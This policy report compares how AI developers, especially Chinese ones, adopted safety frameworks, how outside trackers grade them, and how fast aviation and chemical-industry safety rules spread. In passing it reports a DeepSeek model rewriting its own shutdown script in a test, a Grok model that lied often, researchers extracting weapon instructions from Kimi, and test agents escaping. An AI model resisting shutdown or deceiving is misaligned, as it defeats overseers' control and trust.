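Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework as of 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts graded the same nine developers. The index attributed the three companies' ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than their own leadership, and called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity". It found that Z.ai was more open than its Chinese peers and that Alibaba disclosed more about its models' tendency to misbehave, but it reported no progress for DeepSeek.

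According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch.

The 3.6% figure sounds worse than it is, because the 857 releases must include many minor versions and old models that nobody would expect to be dangerous. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. Its more serious finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. GPT-4's system card had covered all three, however imperfectly, in March 2023.

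Some companies probably test more than they publish. Zhang and colleagues cite a press report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack ability without releasing the results. Mint's *How is China guarding its AI models?* reports that Moonshot reviewed its Kimi models after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Because that review followed a public embarrassment, it is weak evidence of routine testing before release.

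Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, which partly makes up for the companies' silence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing its abilities, security and safeguards on 8 July, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. By then the weights had been public for three weeks, so Z.ai could no longer withhold the model if the findings were bad.

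### DeepSeek breaks the pattern

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns by comparing a new model with those already available:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
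|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the red lines, add protections and get a committee's approval |
| L3 | At or beyond the frontier | Also show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and keep written records |

The policy treats open release as a separate decision from offering the model on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek must test any model it plans to release openly with that service's filters removed, according to Liu (刘, 2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This is sensible because, in a Concordia AI test about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching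 Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy also refers to red lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, so at least one large developer now uses that document.

DeepSeek compares models within each risk area, which avoids the gap in the EU Code's exemption for models weaker than a free one. But its tiers depend on what competitors release. If another company openly releases a dangerous model, DeepSeek can release anything slightly weaker under L1, the lightest tier, on the reasoning that a second such model adds little harm. That reasoning holds for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

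The committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, legal and product, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. The reported conditions govern release, so they would not stop DeepSeek from training a model. Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. That doubt applies equally to the American frameworks, several of which have weakened since 2023.

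### Why so little disclosure?

Chinese developers may publish little about severe risks because their government does not ask them to. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around Shanghai's main AI conference, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance. Companies that must satisfy a regulator on 31 points have less reason to address others voluntarily. If this is the main cause, adding biological and cyberattack tests to the registration procedure should change company behaviour within months, as content tests did.

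Chinese scholars and officials would describe the same facts less critically. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and his co-authors argue that bureaucratic regulators inevitably struggle with fast technical change. They propose matching the regulatory tool to the type of risk. Others describe a deliberate progression from guidance to binding law. A 2025 article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, credited Chinese rules with creating an environment friendly to innovation and openness but also called for a single AI law.

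The government also pays attention to severe risks. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of early warning and emergency response for AI, and the national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted its use in state enterprises and agencies. Restricting the organisations that use an agent fits a system that mainly regulates applications. Western trackers mostly look for company documents, so they would give little credit for these government measures.

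Open-weight release is a weaker explanation for the lack of frameworks. A developer that releases its model's weights can't promise to monitor users, so parts of an American framework would not suit it. But Meta published a framework while releasing open models, and now DeepSeek has too. Mistral, which also releases open weights, had not published one by June 2026 even though it is European and signed the EU Code, so the lack of a framework is not unique to China. A good test of this explanation would be whether companies that release some models openly and keep others on their own servers publish more about the closed ones.

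Chinese companies may also have adopted safeguards later because their models developed dangerous capabilities later. A company with weaker models would not have seen the test results that led Anthropic and OpenAI to turn on their biological safeguards in 2025. DeepSeek's policy is consistent with this, since its strictest tier applies only at the frontier. But Anthropic wrote its framework well before it needed those safeguards, and Singer already described Chinese models as at the frontier in January 2025. Comparing companies when their models score similarly on the same dangerous-capability tests, rather than on the same date, would show how much of the delay this explains.

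Language and disclosure habits probably explain some of the gap. English-speaking trackers can miss Chinese documents, and a company may be used to reporting to its regulator instead of the public. But Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published risk evaluation results, and language can hardly explain that finding. Private testing is harder to rule out. Zhipu stated in its response to the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of safety practices that its latest flagship was the same version that had gone through the final safety tests. This suggests that some companies will disclose more if asked. A confidential review of internal test records, perhaps by CAICT, would show which companies test in private and which do not test at all.

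Some people at the Shanghai conference also argued that American limits on chip sales can undermine safety, presumably because a company short of computing power has less to spare for testing. Companies could support this claim by publishing how much of their computing power they use for safety.

None of this explains why DeepSeek published its policy when it did, but the wording suggests European law as one possible reason. The policy uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", and its four areas closely match the four in the EU Code. The Commission had also gained the power to issue fines only four months earlier. But DeepSeek may equally have been responding to TC260's new framework, to Concordia's test or to its own models' progress. If Alibaba and Z.ai publish similar documents without any change in Chinese rules, the European explanation will look stronger.

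### The dates

| Practice | First in the US or Europe | First clear Chinese case | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge on frontier safety | May 2024, Seoul | May 2024, Zhipu at Seoul; December 2024, AIIA | 0; 7 |
| Developer's own safety framework | 19 September 2023, Anthropic | 3 December 2026, DeepSeek | 38 |
| System card covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests | 14 March 2023, OpenAI | None by 15 September 2026 | At least 42 |
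| Published outside testing | March 2023, GPT-4 | November 2025 at the latest, CAICT | 32 at most |
| Compulsory testing | August 2025, EU | August 2023, mainly for content and users' rights | 24 months earlier |

With DeepSeek's policy, six developers in the set have a safety framework, up from five. Outside testing is the hardest practice to compare, because GPT-4's testers had access before release, while CAICT's published results do not show that any developer changed or delayed a model in response.

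## How outsiders measure adoption

Most English-language trackers read what companies publish and turn it into a score, a grade or a list of broken promises. Their results can differ widely because they count different things. These trackers probably miss some of what Chinese developers do, and they also have trouble finding out what American developers do.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The study of the White House commitments has the simplest method. Wang and colleagues split the eight pledges into 30 indicators based on the pledges' wording. For example, the pledge on societal risks became four indicators, which covered whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers looked for documents that each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator its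 documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Press reports and leaks did not count, so each company largely controlled its own score.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 25 points out of 30 and Apple scored four, but Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

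| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures in the last row differ only because the paper gives conflicting scores for Palantir. Its summary lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero on weight security, but its results table gives the company full marks.

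The 92% for marking also overstates adoption, because companies without audio or image models, including Anthropic, passed automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any pledge.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers doubt the extra two months explain the gap. They suspect the first group's business practices already suited the pledges. If so, much of what the study measured would have happened without the White House pledges.

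### Grades from seven reviewers

The AI Safety Index relies much more on judgment. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on the nine developers under 37 indicators. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

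Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in up to six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores.

| Developer | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 |
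|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. The scorecard appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, but elsewhere in the same edition the institute gives it a C+ for the same score.

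The institute published earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. The first covered six companies, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C. Anthropic has ranked first in every edition since, but no company has scored above a C+.

The two latest editions are the easiest to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators and most of the reviewers stayed the same. Between them, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Part of xAI's fall may come from the two new indicators, which cover military use and how companies respond to serious incidents. Both count towards the current harms grade, and xAI got an F there after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators.

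The grades use evidence only up to 3 June, so they leave out the attack on Hugging Face and DeepSeek's new risk policy. That policy would probably change DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks.

### Why transparency scores fell

The third major tracker measures how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data and energy use to a model's effects after release, and only some of these concern safeguards. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Yet IBM had scored zero for both red-teaming and weight security in the White House study, so a company can be very open without showing much evidence of those safeguards.

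The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The 17-point fall does not necessarily mean that companies became less open, because the index changed. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs the index, the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. It set a higher bar for several and added new ones, including some on how companies acquire data.

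The list of companies had also changed. The four new ones, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged about 49. The newcomers therefore account for roughly eight of the 17 points.

The stricter indicators can explain at most part of the other nine, and neither the averages nor the summary shows how much. Some companies from 2024 dropped out. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but left the 2025 one to the researchers, and its score fell by 37 points. To isolate the effect of the new indicators, someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 list.

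Some of the decline came from reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, both raised their scores significantly despite the stricter list.

The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, also owed a lot to a change in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies used them to publish previously unreleased information, covering 16.6 indicators on average. This is a point in favour of such indexes, because companies disclosed more when asked. Wang and colleagues cite similar evidence from Ranking Digital Rights, an older index of technology companies. A scholar who interviewed companies and campaigners found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy material.

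### Watching for broken promises

An annual score may not show when a company changed its position. The Midas Project, a watchdog whose work informed the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, logs changes to companies' published policies and compares their promises with what they release. This kind of tracker is best for studying timing because it dates each change.

Such a log can also show when companies retreat from their commitments, which a count of published policies would miss. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. All four still have a safety framework, so they still count as adopters.

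A list of broken promises can make the companies that promise most look the worst, because a company that makes no promises can't break any. In June 2026 Mistral had no safety framework, while Anthropic, which had written the most detailed one, drew heavy criticism for revising it. California's rule on publishing framework changes makes such a list easier to keep but does not remove this bias.

### Three verdicts on xAI

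xAI's safety framework shows how widely trackers' assessments can differ. It passed METR's comparison, which checked only whether a framework contained each element.

The institute's reviewers gave the same framework a D for quality. They found some useful analysis of threats, but xAI had not said who would make decisions or set up any body to advise, audit or oversee them. One conclusion was that the thresholds were "effectively non-binding".

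The evidence of practice is weaker still. According to the institute's grading sheet, the model card for Grok 4.1 does not assign it a risk tier under xAI's framework. A watchdog comparing promises with releases would also find that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after promising not to deploy models that lied as often as it did.

According to METR's count, xAI had adopted the safeguard by December 2025, but a regulator who looked for evidence of use might conclude that it still had not.

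Outside testing at Google is a less extreme example. The White House study gave Google a point for using external red-teamers but none for publishing adversarial test results, because Google's report described the tests but not their findings. The Safety Index gives more detail on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which three outside firms tested, some for two to three weeks, with the relevant filters switched off. Google paid the testers for their time and published its own summary of their findings. Whether that counts as independent testing depends on how much weight one gives to the payment and the summary, and a yes-or-no indicator can't record either.

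### Weaknesses in the scores

The trackers count a safeguard as absent if a company hasn't disclosed it, which is unfair to companies that have adopted it privately. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic no point for restricting access to its weights, because its policy discussed access controls without mentioning weights specifically. Anthropic announced a two-person rule in May 2025, too late to count. Google DeepMind similarly said in 2025 that its safety work went well beyond what the Safety Index captured.

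Companies also give themselves credit too easily. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the pledge on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond companies' public disclosures. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, without saying whether it covered AI systems. The researchers were right to reject both claims, since the point of scoring is to avoid relying on companies' own judgments of their compliance.

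The Future of Life Institute often has to rely on what companies report about themselves. It assumes that official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. It does not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose so little.

Reviewers' discretion is harder to assess. Experts can notice that a policy is hollow when a checklist can't, but two experts may weigh the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Reviewers also bring their own views. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, and the index criticises OpenAI for opposing that law. She may not have graded that area, but outsiders can't tell because the grades are confidential.

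The institute's own opinions also enter the index. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can have excellent safeguards and still disagree with such a ban. Donors' influence is less obvious, since Elon Musk gave the institute money in its early years and his company xAI still got an F.

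The trackers also share people and sources, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the Safety Index draws on evidence from AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, another group that rates safety frameworks. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's transparency scores, and Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

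The most serious weakness is that trackers rarely measure whether a safeguard works. The Safety Index does include some test results. In one set, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested whether the companies' models refused hazardous, expert-level virology questions. On a scale where lower is better, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42, Grok 4.3 scored 44, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models both scored 100.

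Google was one of the four developers that had reported filters against biological misuse by August 2025, but its model did about as badly in the test as models from companies with no documented filter. The testers may have used Gemini through a service that lacked some of its filters, and Google may not have intended to block every question on the list. Even so, a tracker that counted filters would have rated Google the same as Anthropic.

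### What the trackers can date

Trackers can usually establish that a document existed by a certain date, which is why many of the dates for majority use are marked "at the latest." The Safety Index now appears about every six months, but the last two editions of the transparency index were 19 months apart, so a change could go unrecorded for over a year unless the company's document is dated. Trackers can also show which companies moved first and which later retreated.

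Outside measures can't show when a company began using a safeguard privately, or whether a pledge caused it to. A snapshot can also make a safeguard appear to come and go. Anthropic ran a controlled trial of how much Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with biology, but didn't run one for Opus 4.7. The Summer 2026 index looked only at Opus 4.7, and its reviewers complained that no company had run such a trial on its flagship model.

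A regulator would need to know when each safeguard started running, which models it covers and how often it fails. Companies hold most of this information. The reports that the EU Code requires and the audits that Illinois will require could supply some of it, though much would stay confidential.

Wang and colleagues propose a less demanding step, in which companies report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, what they did about it and whether they changed anything as a result. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions. Because the page is the company's own account, a regulator should also ask for a start date and a test result for each safeguard listed.

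## How long safety practices took in aviation and the process industries

California made AI safety frameworks compulsory 27 months after the first one appeared. One way to judge whether that was fast is to compare it with aviation and the process industries, which produce chemicals, oil and gas. A single accident in these industries can also kill many people, and there are records of when several of their precautions went from one company's practice to a general requirement. These include ground proximity warnings and crew training in aviation, and hazard studies and offshore safety cases in the process industries.

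### Ground proximity warnings

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside because they don't know how close it is. In the 1960s this happened about 1.5 times per million airline departures, according to Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91*. In the late 1960s Bateman, an American engineer, began work on a device that warned the crew of danger using the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below. Only a few airlines had started fitting it by the early 1970s.

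Earlier accidents prompted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to propose its rule on 12 September 1974. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA issued the final rule 17 days later, with a shorter deadline than it had first proposed. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, credits the crash with finally spurring the FAA to act. The dates only partly support this, because the crash may have sped up the last step but came after the proposal.

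The FAA's rule, *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, required the device to work at any height below 2,500 feet, give both a sound and a visual warning without any action by the crew, and keep warning until the danger had passed. Some commenters argued that existing instruments and procedures gave crews enough warning. The FAA agreed that they did if crews followed them properly, but pointed to accidents that the device might have prevented.

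Airlines had until 1 December 1975 to fit ground proximity warning systems. The FAA had not yet written a technical standard, so at first it approved installations individually. When the airlines' trade association complained of slow certification and late deliveries, the FAA gave airlines that could not meet the deadline another six months.

The FAA took much longer to cover smaller aircraft, extending the rule to smaller jets in 1978 and to propeller-driven turbine aircraft with ten or more seats in 1992. In 2000 it required an improved system, because the first devices detected only the ground directly below and could miss steep ground ahead. By 2015 the accident rate had fallen to 0.15 per million departures. Other improvements in navigation probably contributed, but most of the remaining accidents happened where the law did not require any version of the warning system.

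### Training crews to work together

Crew resource management (CRM) teaches pilots to share information, question one another and use everyone's knowledge. In 1979 American accident investigators blamed a United Airlines crash partly on a captain who had not accepted input from his crew and a flight engineer who had not been assertive enough. NASA held a workshop on the problem that year, and United began the first comprehensive American CRM programme in 1981.

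Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm write in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that some pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school". The courses borrowed heavily from management training, and in one popular exercise pilots chose supplies for surviving on the moon. Later versions dealt more directly with flying.

In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines crash killed 156 people. Both pilots' last training in crew resource management (CRM) was three and a half hours in 1983. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write aviation rules, recommended in June 1988 that airlines train crews together. The FAA published guidance in December 1989, and the next year it offered airlines more freedom over their training if they included CRM.

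The larger airlines took up the offer, but the FAA expected some smaller ones not to. In December 1995 it therefore made CRM training compulsory through *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995). Pilots had to complete their first course by March 1998, and cabin crew and dispatchers by March 1999. Many charter and air taxi operators were not covered until 2011. The 1995 rule was aimed at airlines that had not adopted CRM voluntarily, whereas SB 53 covered few companies that were not already following the practices it required.

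The FAA had proposed a minimum number of training hours, which the pilots' union supported. United called the idea "bankrupt", and the FAA dropped it. Airlines could design their own courses, much as AI developers design their own safety frameworks, but the FAA had to approve each airline's programme. None of the American state laws on frontier AI gives a regulator the power to approve safety frameworks.

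The effect of crew resource management (CRM) training on safety is hard to establish because fatal accidents are too rare and the courses too varied. Helmreich and his colleagues instead observed crews on ordinary flights and surveyed pilots' attitudes. Courses that included simulator practice and regular refreshers changed behaviour. But pilots' acceptance of some basic ideas slipped after a few years, even with refreshers, so having a programme was not enough to keep it effective.

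### Hazard studies in chemical plants

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured search for ways a plant could go wrong. A team works through the design one section at a time, combining a parameter such as flow or pressure with a guide word such as "more" or "no". For "more pressure", the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and whether the existing protections are enough.

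The British chemical company ICI began developing the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in 1964, on the design of a phenol plant, and gave it a full trial in 1968. The motives included preventing operating problems as well as improving safety. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes one large plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that closed within six months of starting up. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI's earlier reviews had also depended too much on who attended.

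On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. ICI tutors taught the first HAZOP courses for outsiders that year through the Institution of Chemical Engineers, and the first was fully booked, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). The Chemical Industries Association published a guide to HAZOP in 1977, and an international standard followed in 2001.

British rules from 1984 required operators of the most hazardous onshore sites to write a safety report but did not require them to use HAZOP. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator's 1992 process safety rule listed HAZOP as one of several methods companies could use. HAZOP thus became expected practice without a general duty to use it. The EU Code gives classifiers a similar status by naming them as an example.

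The method spread faster than the skill to use it. Crawley writes that in the 1980s some companies considered the job done once the team had met, and did not record whether anyone had acted on its findings. Many people who led the studies had only a few days' experience. The studies could still be valuable. A 1984 study for the Clyde oil platform found that gas might blow out a liquid seal in the drilling equipment, and engineers deepened the seal. Crawley says that Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in 2010, had an off-the-shelf version of the same equipment, and gas blew out its seal.

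### Offshore safety cases

In a safety case, a company must show a regulator, with evidence, that it has found and controlled its major hazards. The British nuclear industry had the idea decades before the offshore industry did. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the idea to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Flixborough and a 1976 release of toxic dioxin at Seveso, in Italy, led to 1984 rules that required safety reports for onshore sites but not offshore ones.

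On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A week later, the government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a judge. He published 106 recommendations on 12 November 1990, and the government immediately accepted them all. Ministers made the safety case regulations in November 1992, and the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. After 30 November 1995, no platform could legally operate without a safety case that the regulator had accepted.

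Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's new offshore division, explains in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* why acceptance of safety cases mattered. Onshore companies only had to supply certain information, but offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. Barrell thought it would be inconsistent to demand this and then not judge it. Judging the cases required more staff, and his division grew from about 100 people to 226 in a year, with a target of about 400.

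Operators submitted 214 of the first 215 safety cases on time and the other a day late, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. It also reported evidence that risk had fallen substantially, but the evidence came from figures in a limited number of the companies' own safety cases.

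The regulations were only one cause of change. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Drilling rig managers complained that the rules responded to an accident on a very different kind of installation.

### Counting the years

The table shows the number of years from first use, with dates rounded where the record is vague. It leaves out joint pledges and majority use because none of the four cases has a clear date for either.

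| Milestone | Ground proximity warnings | Crew training | HAZOP | Offshore safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First documented use | About 1970 (0) | 1981, United (0) | 1968, ICI's full trial (0) | 1965 at the earliest, in the nuclear industry (0) |
| Guide, standard or inquiry report | 1975, equipment standard (5) | 1989, FAA guidance (8) | 1977, industry guide (9) | 1990, Cullen report (25) |
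| Rule issued | December 1974 (about 5) | December 1995 (14) | 1992, as one option in a US rule (24) | November 1992 (27) |
| Duty in force | December 1975 (about 6) | March 1998, for pilots (17) | None that requires HAZOP specifically | May 1993 (28) |

Safety cases became a legal duty for offshore platforms just under five years after the Piper Alpha disaster, and it was almost seven and a half years before every platform needed an accepted one. Adoption looks slower when counted from the safety case's earlier use in the nuclear industry.

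Even the quickest of these cases took longer than the AI duties on safety frameworks (27 months), system cards (34 months) and content marking (36 months). The Illinois audit took 58 months, which is closer to the pace in aviation and the process industries.

Most of the time it took to make a safety practice mandatory passed before a rule was proposed, while willing companies were adopting the practice and evidence against leaving it optional was building up. The FAA needed three months to turn its ground proximity proposal into a rule, and a year to do the same for crew training.

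### What set the pace

Independent investigators made specific demands after accidents. The NTSB did not have to defend the FAA's earlier decisions, and it could say publicly what the FAA ought to require. Cullen's inquiry did the same for offshore safety. The outsiders who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did so at OpenAI's invitation, and the company could have chosen to have no outside investigation.

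Reports of near misses let an industry learn without waiting for deaths. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the TWA crash also prompted calls for voluntary, confidential reporting, and NASA has run such a system since 1976. Pilots can admit mistakes with some protection from punishment. Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. California's AI incident reporting is compulsory, but its narrow scope could exclude the kind of near miss that aviation has learned from.

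Certification let regulators require a safety practice as a condition of operating. Airlines already needed the FAA's approval to change an aircraft's equipment, and under the 1974 rule a large aircraft generally could not take off without a working warning system. An oil company without an accepted safety case had to shut its platform. Being grounded or shut down is a much stronger incentive than the fines under SB 53. Certification can also cause delays, as it did when the airlines asked for more time.

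Professional bodies mattered most for HAZOP. Engineers from competing companies learned the method on the same courses and had a common guide to applying it. Frontier AI has no established institution that trains and qualifies evaluators in this way. Insurers can also press for precautions by raising prices or refusing cover, but the official accounts of the aviation and offshore rules credit accidents, investigators and inquiries.

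Long equipment lives slowed all of this down, because regulators had to deal with aircraft and platforms designed before the rules existed. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases* (Wendes, 1992) describes how the oil company BP had to assess 28 installations at the same time. A frontier developer replaces its models within months, so it can add a new safeguard to its whole range quickly. That turnover also makes evidence go out of date. A warning system that the FAA approved in 1975 was still the same device a year later, but a test of one model may provide little evidence about its successor.

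### How far the analogy holds

All four practices were eventually adopted, so they make the older industries look faster than they were. A device that airlines rejected, or a method that ICI's competitors ignored, has no adoption date. The sample of eight AI safeguards has the same bias, because they were chosen for having spread.

The rules also differ in what they require. The FAA required a device that gave particular warnings under particular conditions, and its inspectors could check whether it did. Most of the AI duties require a company to publish a document and follow it, so comparing the two by date alone makes AI's progress look better than it was. Crew training is a closer match to the AI duties, because an airline could meet the requirement with a course that its pilots ignored. A closer AI equivalent to the ground proximity rule would require a classifier to stop a stated share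 of attacks in a test the developer did not design, and no jurisdiction has such a rule.

The analogy is strongest for safety cases and HAZOP, which engineers developed partly to deal with plants that had little operating history. Under both methods, the company has to explain why its design is safe and the regulator looks for gaps, so the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which design is safe. OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation during frontier training follows similar logic.

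The main argument against it is that these industries understood the systems they were examining. A HAZOP team knows what high pressure does to a vessel, so a short list of guide words can cover most of what might go wrong. Nobody has a comparable list for a model that can write its own plans and may behave differently when it recognises a test. Even offshore, some managers doubted the precise risk figures in their safety cases, and Barrell warned against using such estimates mechanically. Such estimates would be much less reliable for AI.

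Barrell observed that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government examine their rules. Aviation could improve this way because each crash, however terrible, did limited damage, and investigators could study the wreckage before the next one. Learning from accidents is tolerable for most AI failures, including test agents that escape and attack another company, but it is a very bad way to learn about a model that helps someone start a pandemic. For the worst risks, regulators would have to require safeguards before an accident prompts them to.
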